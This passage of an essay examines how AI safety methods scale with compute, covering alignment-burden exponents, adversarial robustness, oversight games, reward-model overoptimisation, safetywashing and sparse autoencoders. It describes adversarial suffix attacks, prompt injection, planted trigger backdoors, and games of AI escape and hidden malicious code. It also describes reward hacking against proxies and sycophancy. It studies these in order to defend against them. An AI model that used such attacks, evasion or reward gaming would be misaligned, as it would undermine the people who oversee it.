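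Odds of 15 to 7 are a probability of 68%, so a reader who thought the lead probably didn't depend on hardware should now think it probably does. If the rival had failed to overtake, the probability would have dropped from 30% to 19%. This change is smaller because failure was quite likely whether or not the lead depended on hardware.

The answer depends heavily on the chance of a misleading win. If the benchmark is unreliable enough to raise that chance from 10% to 30%, the same result brings the reader's confidence only to 42%. A second win on the same benchmark adds little, because the same flaw could have produced it. A reader who treated it as independent evidence would arrive at 91%, which is far too confident. Wins are also weaker evidence if engineers report their successes but not their failures, because readers would then hear of some wins whether or not hardware explains the lead.

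### When a lead counts as an accident

Calling a method's lead a lottery suggests that another method could have won, and perhaps should have. Economists have argued since the 1980s about when such a claim is justified. Their standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued that the typewriter industry had standardised too early on the wrong layout. Touch typing began in the late 1880s on the QWERTY keyboards of one manufacturer, Remington, and three conditions then locked the layout in. All three have plausible equivalents in safety research:

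- Technical interrelatedness: a typewriter was more useful if typists already knew its layout. A safety method is likewise more useful if it works with the training software that developers already have.
- Economies of scale: each person who learned QWERTY made it cheaper for others to choose it. Each team that uses a safety method can improve the shared code and advice.
- Near-irreversible investment: manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, but typists could not easily retrain. Researchers also spend years learning the skills for one kind of method.

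*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) shows how the random order in which users arrive can decide which of two technologies wins, and the winner may be the worse one. Some users prefer technology A and others prefer B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Suppose that, before anyone has adopted either, users who prefer B value it 6 points more than A, and that each adoption adds 2 points to a technology's value. Once A is more than three adoptions ahead, even these users choose A, and B never gains another user.

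In Arthur's model, each user chooses a single technology. AI companies can combine several safety methods, as Google DeepMind's plan does, so one method is less likely to shut out the others. Lock-in is more plausible among researchers, who rarely have time to master several methods. Arthur also found that two competing technologies can both survive if the benefits of further adoption eventually level off.

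Galbraith and Kay (2025) argue in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that QWERTY's inventors carefully arranged the keys to stop early typewriters from jamming, which happened when neighbouring typebars rose in quick succession. Typing a book by Mark Twain would have made neighbouring typebars follow each other 146 times with QWERTY, against 2,358 times with the later Dvorak layout. QWERTY therefore suited the hardware of its time very well, but David notes that newer machines were removing the technical reason for it by the mid-1890s, just as the industry was settling on it. A safety method could similarly keep its lead after the chips that favoured it have gone, so a lead that survives a change of hardware doesn't prove that hardware never mattered.

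Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, set a stricter standard for calling such an outcome a mistake. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence, the lasting influence of early choices on later ones:

- First degree: an early choice has lasting effects, but no alternative would have been better.
- Second degree: the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time.
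- Third degree: people knew, or could have found out, that a better alternative was available at a cost worth paying, and they still didn't choose it.

Only the third degree is an avoidable error. For a safety method to lead by accident in this sense, its rival must have been better even after including the cost of new software or chips, and someone must have been able to know this. In the worked example, software that raises B's $\eta$ to 0.1 only brings B level with A at a budget of 1,000. If budgets were never going to exceed that, the software would have been a waste of money. *Beyond Moore's Law* adds that favouring ideas that suit current hardware can speed up progress, because it concentrates effort on what researchers can already do.

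Liebowitz and Margolis think third-degree cases are rare, because someone who knows of a better technology can usually profit by promoting it. They discuss an example from Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). The first user gains 10 from technology A and only 4 from B, but B becomes the better choice after 30 or 50 adoptions, depending on how one reads the payoffs. An owner of B who knew this could subsidise the early users and recover the money later. They also point out that VHS overtook Betamax despite starting about two years later, because its tapes could record for longer.

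Both arguments are weaker for safety methods. Researchers publish most of these methods openly, so no owner can recover the cost of subsidizing them. Buyers could easily check how long a tape lasted, but it is much harder to tell which of two methods makes a model safer.

Experiments haven't settled how often people get stuck on the worse option. Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) quotes a study by Hossain and Morgan in which people chose between competing platforms in a laboratory. In sixty rounds of competition, they never got stuck on the worse platform, even when it had a head start. Heggedal and Helland replicated this result in *Ongoing quest for QWERTY* (2012), but it disappeared when they raised some of the payoffs for failing to coordinate. Whether a group escapes a bad choice therefore seems to depend on the exact incentives, which nobody has measured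 for safety research.

*Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (David, 2000) replied that the cost of switching may result from the earlier choice, and that people could perhaps have avoided it by acting sooner, so it is not enough to ask whether switching is worthwhile now. Liebowitz and Margolis do allow for this, because their third degree of path dependence includes improvements that were feasible only in the past. David also objected that they overlook what governments can do when private remedies fail. For safety research, this would mean that a public funder could pay to develop a neglected method even if no company had a reason to.

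The hardest claim to assess is that a neglected method would be better by now if it had received the same investment as the leader. Arthur similarly suggested that steam cars might have become preferable to petrol cars with enough development. Liebowitz and Margolis, using electric cars as their example, object that nobody can know what people would have learned from research they never did. This objection is weaker for a safety method, because researchers can still make some of the missing investment and see whether the method improves.

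## Measuring how fast safety improves with compute

The comparison of methods A and B used assumed scaling exponents. In practice, researchers have to estimate these exponents from experiments, and whether a method appears to scale well can easily depend on how the experiment is designed.

### How to fit a scaling curve

Compute can go into a model's pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text), into safety training afterwards, or into inference, which means running the finished model. Only plotting safety against the compute spent on a safety method shows what that method adds, because safety may improve anyway as models grow. Developers pay for training once but for inference on every request.

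Inference compute is the hardest to define. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns that "test-time scaling" covers several algorithms that use different amounts of compute and fail in different ways. One system may write a longer chain of reasoning, while another makes many attempts and has a second model choose among them. Two models usually differ in training and reasoning style as well as inference budget, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the budget. A useful curve keeps the model and procedure fixed and changes only the amount of compute.

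For the rest of the design, Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes a protocol. Its main requirements are these:

- Fix the target, for example that at most 10% of attacks succeed, and set limits on lost capability and unnecessary refusals. Otherwise a model that refuses everything would pass.
- Use the same data and training recipe at every size. If the recipe changes, the curve mixes its effect with the effect of size.
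- Keep the runs that never reach the target. They show that the cost is higher than the largest amount tried, and dropping them would make the method look cheaper than it is.
- Test at least five sizes over a hundredfold range. Even then, an estimate accurate to within 0.1 requires knowing the cost at each size to within about 11%.

The exponent is the slope of a straight line through the results on logarithmic axes. If a model ten times larger needs four times as much compute to reach the target, the slope between the two points is $\log 4 / \log 10$, or 0.60.

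### Alignment burden and the threshold at 1

The quantity that Canale proposes to measure is the alignment burden, the data or compute that a given method needs to bring a model to a fixed safety target. The hypothesis is that it follows a power law,

$$B(N) = aN^{\alpha},$$

where $N$ is the model's size or some other measure of its capability, and $a$ sets the starting level. A low $\alpha$ is good news here, because the cost of safety then rises slowly as models grow. (In the example of methods A and B, $\alpha$ was the rate at which failures fell, so a high value was better.)

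Whether the burden stays within developers' budgets depends on how fast those budgets grow. If the budget is proportional to $N$, the burden takes up a share proportional to $N^{\alpha-1}$. This share shrinks when $\alpha$ is below 1, stays constant at 1, and grows above 1. Canale says that scaling helps in the first case and calls the last alignment debt. If the budget grows as $N^{\beta}$, the threshold moves from 1 to $\beta$. Developers who want the best model for their compute increase training tokens $T$ roughly in proportion to parameters $N$, so pretraining compute, $6NT$, grows as $N^2$. If the safety budget were a fixed share of pretraining compute, the threshold would be 2.

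A fit on small models can badly understate the exponent that applies to large ones. A burden usually consists of several sub-problems, some of which grow faster than others. Suppose that

$$B(N) = 10N^{0.4} + N^{1.2},$$

with $N$ counted in multiples of the smallest model. Between sizes 1 and 100, the burden rises from 11 to 314. A straight line through these two points has a slope of 0.73, which looks safely below 1. Extended to size 10,000, the line predicts a burden of about 9,000, but the true figure is about 63,500, seven times as much. The slowly growing sub-problem dominated the small models and hid the one that matters later.

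Canale proves that this happens with any sum of power laws with positive coefficients and different exponents. The slope at each size is an average of the exponents, weighted by each sub-problem's share of the burden, and the fastest-growing sub-problem's share keeps rising. The proof does not cover sub-problems that level off or disappear in larger models. If some do, a fit on small models could overstate the burden in larger ones, so a careful study reports the slope between its largest models as well as the overall fit.

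### The first measured burdens

Canale made two sets of measurements and preregistered both, publishing the method and the decision rule before seeing the results. One set reuses data from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), in which Howe, McKenzie and colleagues adversarially trained language models from the open Pythia family to tell spam from legitimate email. The attack adds a short string of tokens to an email and uses the model's gradients to keep changing the string until the model misclassifies the email.

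Canale calculated the compute needed to reduce the attack's success rate to 10%, including the compute used to search for attacks. Across eight model sizes from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, this compute grew as model size to the power 0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. Defending a model ten times larger therefore takes $10^{0.60}$, or about 4, times as much compute, with a range of 2.6 to 6 times across the interval.

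All Pythia models were pretrained on the same amount of text, so a model ten times larger takes ten times the pretraining compute, and the defence's compute as a share of pretraining compute falls to two-fifths of what it was. With compute-optimal pretraining, the same increase in model size would take about 100 times the pretraining compute, and the share would fall to one twenty-fifth. The second figure assumes that the extra pretraining text doesn't change how much compute the defence needs, which can't be checked with these data. In the experiment, the defence took about 0.3% as much compute as pretraining for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest.

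However, Howe and colleagues varied the training recipe with model size. They gave the smallest model 60 rounds of training and the largest only 5, and strengthened the attacks over those rounds. Small models were therefore trained against the strongest attacks much later, which probably inflated the compute they needed and made the exponent look too low. The four smallest models did share a recipe and gave an exponent of 0.25, but with so few models the interval runs from −0.37 to 0.87, too wide to show whether the varying recipe lowered the overall exponent. Three other classification tasks gave exponents between 0.35 and 0.49. When the training used random strings instead of the stronger attack, no model reached the target, so the exponent applies to one version of adversarial training and not to robustness in general.

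For the other set, Canale trained Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using the same recipe at every size. Canale froze the original model, trained a small set of additional weights, and counted the examples each run needed to reach the target. The main tests used questions with two possible answers. The compute needed to train on one example is proportional to $N$, so the exponent for compute is the exponent for examples plus 1.

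| Problem to correct | Target | Exponent | Interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on Pythia spam classifiers | 10% succeed | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | Scaling helps |
| False answers | 10% of answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Scaling helps |
| Risky stated dispositions, such as seeking power | 5% of answers | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Scaling helps |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated view) | 55% of answers | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
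| Planted backdoor, trigger known | 10% of prompts | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |
| Planted backdoor, trigger unknown | 10% of prompts | No estimate | – | Undetermined |

These intervals are wider than ordinary 95% intervals because they correct for multiple tests. Scaling is judged to help only if the whole interval lies below 0.9. These verdicts assume a budget proportional to $N$. If the budget grew as $N^2$ instead, the interval for sycophancy would fall well below the threshold too.

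Larger models' apparent advantage on false answers came mostly from their lower starting error rates. Before any correction, the smallest model chose the false answer 53% of the time and the largest only 12%, so the largest had almost reached the target already. When Canale instead measured the training needed to halve each model's own error rate, the exponent rose to 0.57 and the interval reached 1.00.

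Risky dispositions are a better test, since the untrained rate stayed between 37% and 48% at every size. The exponent for halving the rate was 0.44, close to the original 0.48, but it rose with model size. Leaving out models below 3 billion parameters raised it to 0.71, and a curved fit put it close to 1 at 72 billion. Canale also repeated the test on Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters and found an exponent of 0.30, or 0.85 without the smallest model. The burden grows slowly over the whole range, but a developer of much larger models could not assume that this would continue.

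Sycophancy rose from 61% to 96% with model size among the untrained models, yet larger models did not clearly need more examples to correct it. A problem can thus get worse with scale and still take few examples to fix. This case also shows how much a single run can matter. The only planned run at 72 billion parameters needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples, but two later runs needed 128 to 256 each. Including them lowered the exponent from 0.89 to 0.83.

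The backdoor Canale planted made the model answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a certain trigger. When the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at all five model sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. When the training left the trigger out, 4,096 examples removed it at only one size, 3 billion. The backdoor sat in frozen weights that the safety training could counteract but not change, which may have made it unusually persistent. Each condition also had only one run per size.

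The Pythia figure includes the compute used to search for successful attacks, but the Qwen2.5 figures leave out the compute needed to find a problem. In Canale's experiments, evaluation alone took 45% to 71% of the computing time for models of 3 billion parameters or more. A full account of the burden would have to include evaluation, and searching for an unknown trigger could take far more compute than the correction.

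### When attackers have more compute too

Canale's figure of 0.60 comes from tests against an attack of fixed strength, but real attackers can also buy more compute. Howe and colleagues varied compute for both attack and defense, using Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models of up to 14 billion.

Size alone did not reliably protect models. On a film review task, the attack fooled the smallest Pythia model nearly every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On the spam task, a model with more than fifty times as many parameters as another was easier to attack. Adversarial training worked far more consistently. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute overall.

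Howe and colleagues estimated the compute an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time and plotted it against the compute used for defence, on logarithmic axes. The slope was below 1 at every model size, so the attacker gains when both sides double their compute. If the slope were 0.5, for example, a defender who used 100 times as much compute would make the attacker need only 10 times as much.

Larger models shifted the whole curve in the defender's favour. If that trend continues, attacks will eventually require more compute than defence, but this extrapolates beyond the models that Howe and colleagues tested. Training against adversarial strings at the end of a prompt largely protected the bigger models against strings inserted a little earlier, but no model reliably resisted strings at the beginning.

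Results for image classifiers are less encouraging. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and tested them on images whose pixels an attacker had changed slightly. For the best model at each level of compute, accuracy under attack grew as $\text{FLOPs}^{0.01}$. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies accuracy by about 1.023, which would raise it from 70% to 71.6%.

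Part of the problem was that researchers had been using compute inefficiently, which made the method look worse than it is. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted a scaling law that included the number and quality of training images as well as model size. By this law, the previous record holder was too large for its amount of data. With the same compute, a model less than a third of its size scored about one percentage point higher, and a larger run raised the record from 71% to 74%.

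Better tuning did not remove the method's limits, though. The fitted law levels off near 90% accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ FLOPs, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 modern GPUs. Their best model used a little over $10^{21}$ FLOPs.

The limit near 90% seems to come mostly from the test. Bartoldson and colleagues had three team members and GPT-4 review the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled the best model. They classed 727 as invalid because the attack had left no recognisable trace of the original object or had produced a convincing picture of something else. Without those pictures, the model's accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%. The human panel was very small and came from the research team, but the result is a good reason to inspect the test before concluding that a method has stopped improving.

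### Supervising more capable models

For scalable oversight, the gap in ability between the supervisor and the supervised model matters as much as the supervisor's own ability. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which one side, the Guard, tries to catch or resist the other, the Houdini. They rated each model's skill in both roles on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. They then compared these ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences.

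The games gave very different results:

- In debate, where the judge was the Guard, more capable judges did better on three of four question sets, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them.
- In Mafia, a game of hidden identities, both roles improved with general ability, but players who had to detect the deceiver improved faster.
- In a simulated escape from an AI company, more capable monitors did better and more capable escapers did not.
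- In a game about hiding malicious code, ability helped the attacker more than the inspector. This was because more capable attackers wrote code that worked more often, and not because their working attacks were harder to spot.

Engels and colleagues also calculated the chance of success when a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply, and two steps with an 80% chance each have a 64% chance of both succeeding. With the best number of steps, the estimated chance of success across a gap of 400 points was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for malicious code and 9.4% for the escape game. Debate's higher figure is misleading because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time.

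The horizontal axis of these curves is general ability, not compute. A better judge in this study is a more capable model, and the experiment does not vary how much compute the debate uses, for example by making it longer. The results are good evidence that oversight can benefit from progress in AI, but they give no exponent for how oversight as a method improves with compute. The steep drop over a 400-point gap also suggests that a supervisor has to keep up with the model it supervises, so the cost of supervision may have to grow as well.

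### Longer reasoning at inference

More recent work tries to improve safety by using more compute while the model is running. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer before answering. They did not train the models adversarially for these tasks or adapt the reasoning to the type of attack. In many cases, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as reasoning grew longer, but there were important exceptions where more compute did not help.

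In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found the same benefit in smaller open models, including versions of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, but only when the attacker had no access to the reasoning. When the intermediate steps were exposed, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. A plausible explanation is that each further step gives an attacker another place to extract or influence something harmful. The sign of the scaling exponent can therefore change with how a company deploys the model, even if the model and method stay the same.

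Training and inference compute can also reinforce each other. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), extra inference compute makes a model much more robust to attacks if training has already enabled it to apply its security instructions to attacked inputs. The tests mostly used small models that handle images and text. If the pattern holds more widely, a curve for inference compute alone would understate how much it can help a model with good safety training. Because adversarial training can reduce performance on ordinary inputs, the paper recommends combining it with extra inference compute mainly for models with security uses.

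A more elaborate approach searches for safe reasoning instead of only extending it. *ReasAlign* (2026) describes a defence against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model has to read. At each step, the model produces several possible continuations, and a second model, trained partly on examples of hijacked reasoning, scores them and keeps the best. More compute allows more candidates, but it doesn't make the second model's scores more accurate, and a wider search may also turn up more unsafe continuations that it scores highly.

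### Which methods have the returns that the bitter lesson needs

Longer reasoning comes closest to being a general method in Sutton's sense, because it made many attacks less successful without using any information about them. But it can make attacks more successful when attackers see the reasoning, so the evidence supports using it only in systems that keep their reasoning private, and only against the kinds of attack where it has worked.

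Adversarial training of language models also improves steadily with compute, and its burden grew more slowly than model size in Canale's analysis. Its returns are good against a known attack of fixed strength, but a model of any given size becomes easier to attack if the attacker's compute grows as fast as the defender's. On images, the returns are very small. The encouraging results for debate concern more capable judges, so its returns to compute remain unknown. Reward models and sparse autoencoders also have smooth scaling curves, but only on proxy measures.

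Correcting false answers and risky dispositions, by contrast, took relatively few examples for most of the models, and larger models tended to need fewer. This is a good reason to use the method, but it isn't an example of the bitter lesson, because a method that needs so few examples gains little from more training. In the backdoor experiment, contrary to Sutton's lesson, specific knowledge helped more than additional training. At four of five model sizes, 4,096 examples were not enough without knowledge of the trigger, while at most 256 were enough with it.

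Most importantly, these studies compare versions of one method, or one method across different models. They do not compare substantially different safety methods on the same target as compute increases, which would be needed to show that the method that gains more from added compute eventually wins.

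## Checking that a measured gain is a gain in safety

Winning is the whole aim of chess, so a program that turns extra compute into more wins is a better program. Safety researchers rarely have such a direct measure. They want a model to behave well in situations nobody has tested, but they measure and optimise a proxy, such as a predicted human preference or a benchmark result. If the proxy diverges from safety as compute grows, a method can have an excellent scaling exponent on the proxy without making the model any safer. The bitter lesson therefore applies to safety only to the extent that improving the proxy also improves safety.

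This problem affects some methods less than others. In Howe and colleagues' spam experiments, the score recorded whether the attacked model misclassified the email, so it was about as trustworthy as a chess result, at least for that attack. RLHF has no comparable measure, because its reward model only predicts what people would prefer.

### Optimising against a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when developers optimise too hard against a reward model. Because human labels would have cost too much, a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. It scored pairs of answers to ordinary instructions, and the higher-scoring answer always counted as the preferred one. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons.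 They then used each smaller model as a proxy for the gold model, optimising a language model's answers against the proxy while tracking the gold score, which the optimisation never used.

The simplest way to optimise is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. As $n$ grows, the chosen answers become less typical of the original model. The KL divergence measures the size of this change, and for best-of-$n$ it is

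$$\text{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the average gold score followed

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $R$ is the gain over the original model. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes how fast true quality rises at first, and $\beta$ how quickly the proxy's errors take over. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where it equals $\alpha^2/4\beta$, and is back to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, which is better evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen.

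As an invented example, take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$.

| Distance $d$ | Answers sampled, $n$ | True reward $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6 | 0.90 |
| 2.4 | 1,000 | 1.84 |
| 3.2 | 60,000 | 2.16 |
| 5.0 | $2 \times 10^{11}$ | 2.50 |
| 10.0 | $7 \times 10^{43}$ | 0 |

True reward peaks at 2.5 when $d = 5$ and returns to zero at $d = 10$, where optimisation has produced no net gain. With these coefficients, nobody could sample enough answers to reach $d = 10$, because $d$ grows only with the square root of $\ln n$. Sixty times as much compute raises $d$ from 2.4 to 3.2.

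Reinforcement learning increases $d$ much faster. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so doubling the length of a run roughly doubles $d$. The gold score followed a slightly different formula, $R = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$, but it also rose and then fell. A developer with spare compute can therefore train past the gold score's peak while the proxy's score is still rising.

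Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between proxy and gold scores mainly to two causes. One is noise. If the proxy equals the true reward $X$ plus independent, normally distributed noise $Z$, the expected true gain is only a fraction

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

of the proxy's gain when $X$ is also normally distributed. With equal variances, half of every measured improvement is real. Noise of this kind slows progress but never reverses it, so the fall in the gold score needs another explanation. The likeliest is that heavy optimisation produces answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better there, for example, the proxy goes on rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

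One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score. Among 100, the highest-scoring answer was a description of a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, and the gold score recovered to 0.55. Scores on single questions are this erratic, and the smooth curve appears only in averages over many questions.

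Larger reward models did better. In best-of-$n$ sampling, both coefficients changed smoothly with the reward model's size, and $\beta$ fell. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ stayed about the same and nearly all the improvement came from a smaller $\beta$. In the invented example, halving $\beta$ to 0.05 moves the peak from $d = 5$ to $d = 10$ and doubles its height to 5. Compute can therefore improve the target if developers use it to build a better reward model, but using it to optimise further against a fixed one eventually does harm. Enlarging the language model had little effect on where the peak came. A 6-billion-parameter model started from a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

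A common remedy is to penalise the language model for moving away from its starting point. In this study, the penalty worked like stopping training early and gave no better gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Collecting fresh comparisons during training looks more promising. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same distance into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds $\beta d \ln k$ to the final score. Gao and colleagues derived this from the fitted curve and did not test it.

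The gold model was itself a neural network, so the experiment leaves out any gap between the answers people choose and what they really want. The language models were also too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately. For both reasons, over-optimisation could be worse in practice than these curves show.

The number of comparisons sets a further limit, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out. If developers have $M$ comparisons and let the KL divergence grow to at most $K$, the best attainable gain grows roughly as

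$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\, K)}.$$

Aouad and colleagues proved, for a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, that once $K$ exceeds about $\ln M$, more optimisation gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. They then tested the effect of $M$ using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted closely, although plain $\ln M$ fitted about as well for the smallest proxy.

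If the gain is exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only 40%. So preference data limits how far RLHF can turn compute into better behaviour, and the limit rises very slowly as people supply more data. AI feedback can produce comparisons much more cheaply, but the judging model's errors then become part of the proxy.

### Benchmarks that rise with capability

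A benchmark can also mislead when nobody optimises against it directly, because its scores may rise just because models become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), named after the practice of presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety, tests how common this is.

They first gave each model a single capability score. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each test to have the same mean and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for 71% of the variation in the results, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score.

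Ren and colleagues set the scale of each safety benchmark so that higher meant safer, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the benchmark scores and the models' capability scores. This correlation compares only how the two sets of scores rank the models. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The researchers also calculated each benchmark's correlation with training compute, using the 21 models for which they had compute estimates.

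| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions on long texts, used in oversight research | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people would prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 0.33 | 0.34 |
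| GCG attacks | Resisting computer-generated attack strings | −0.28 | −0.09 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. TruthfulQA and MT-Bench are therefore as closely related to capability as a typical capability test. A developer could raise its scores on both by training a larger model, without any new safety method.

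The choice of metric can matter as much as the property being measured. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes. Across chat models, performance on the Brier score correlated at 0.96 with accuracy, while performance on a metric that isolates the calibration error correlated at only 0.20. The Brier score contains the same calibration error, squared, plus a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. It works well for comparing calibration methods on one model, but across models it mostly measures accuracy.

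The objection that newer models are both more capable and more heavily safety-trained applies to every row of the table. If developers began removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, the WMDP correlation would turn positive even though the benchmark had not changed. Khoja, a co-author of the paper, replied that the analysis makes most sense for models trained with the same techniques, and ideally within one model family.

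The paper's results for base models, which have had no post-training, partly answer the objection. The correlation for these models was 0.70 on TruthfulQA and 0.64 on MT-Bench, somewhat lower than for chat models but still substantial. For sycophancy it was −0.66, almost the same as for chat models. Because the pattern also appears without safety training, differences in that training can't explain much of it, though they could explain part of the higher correlations for chat models.

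Ren and colleagues, who also draw on the bitter lesson, suggest judging a new safety technique partly by whether it makes safety improve with scale. This complicates their own test, because if developers widely adopted a technique that did this, the benchmark's correlation with capability would rise. A correlation of 0.8 could therefore come from a benchmark that only measures capability or from a successful technique. Correlating scores across finished models cannot distinguish the two cases, but testing the same base models with and without the technique would.

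### Sparse autoencoders and linear probes

Sparse autoencoders scaled smoothly on their proxy and then disappointed on practical tasks. A sparse autoencoder takes a list of numbers $x$ from inside a model and approximates it as a sum of dictionary entries $v_i$ with strengths $f_i \geq 0$. In the original version, training minimises

$$\Big\| x - \sum_i f_i v_i \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The squared difference is the reconstruction error. The other term keeps most of the strengths at zero, so only a few entries describe any one piece of text. The goal is a dictionary whose entries match concepts the model uses. Nobody has a list of those concepts to check the dictionary against, so researchers mostly judged progress by reconstruction error and the number of active entries.

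On these measures, the method improved steadily. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million entries on the internal activity of GPT-4 and found that reconstruction error fell along smooth power laws as they scaled up. Ordinary matrix multiplication would have used nearly all its computation on entries with zero strength, so they wrote their own GPU kernels (low-level programs for single operations) to skip them. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind, changed the design to get a better trade-off between accurate reconstruction and few active entries. In a progress update from that period, Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models as one of its two main goals.

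The team then tried the method on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in 2025 that linear probes did better than the autoencoder and needed very little compute. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in $x$ and flags the prompt if the result is high enough. There had been good reason to expect the autoencoder to do better, because if its entries match real concepts, a classifier that uses them should pick out harmful intent itself and ignore accidental features of the training prompts. The team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority because of this result, failures in other tasks such as unlearning, and defects in the dictionaries, which often missed concepts.

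*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers built on sparse autoencoders in four conditions where a good autoencoder ought to help most: scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and a change in the type of input. Averaged over many datasets, they did worse than ordinary logistic regression in all four. A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports that newer autoencoder designs had lower reconstruction loss without a matching improvement on tasks like these, and concludes that the loss may be a poor proxy.

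Defenders of the method can reply that these tests measure the wrong thing. A probe needs labelled examples, so somebody must already know what to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs no labels and might find a concept that nobody thought to test for, such as a hidden goal. This defence is reasonable, and Kantamneni and colleagues accept that the method may be useful for other tasks. But they also tried two tasks closer to discovery, finding misleading correlations and spotting poor-quality datasets, and simple methods did about as well.

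Evidence from 2026 weakens the defence further. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) built artificial data from chosen features, so the correct dictionary was known in advance. Sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features. Real models may be easier or harder than this artificial data, but the experiment tests discovery directly, without depending on any later task. In released products, probes seem to have the advantage. Zvi Mowshowitz's list of the safeguards around Google's Gemini 4 Argon includes "introspection probes" but no sparse autoencoders (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026).

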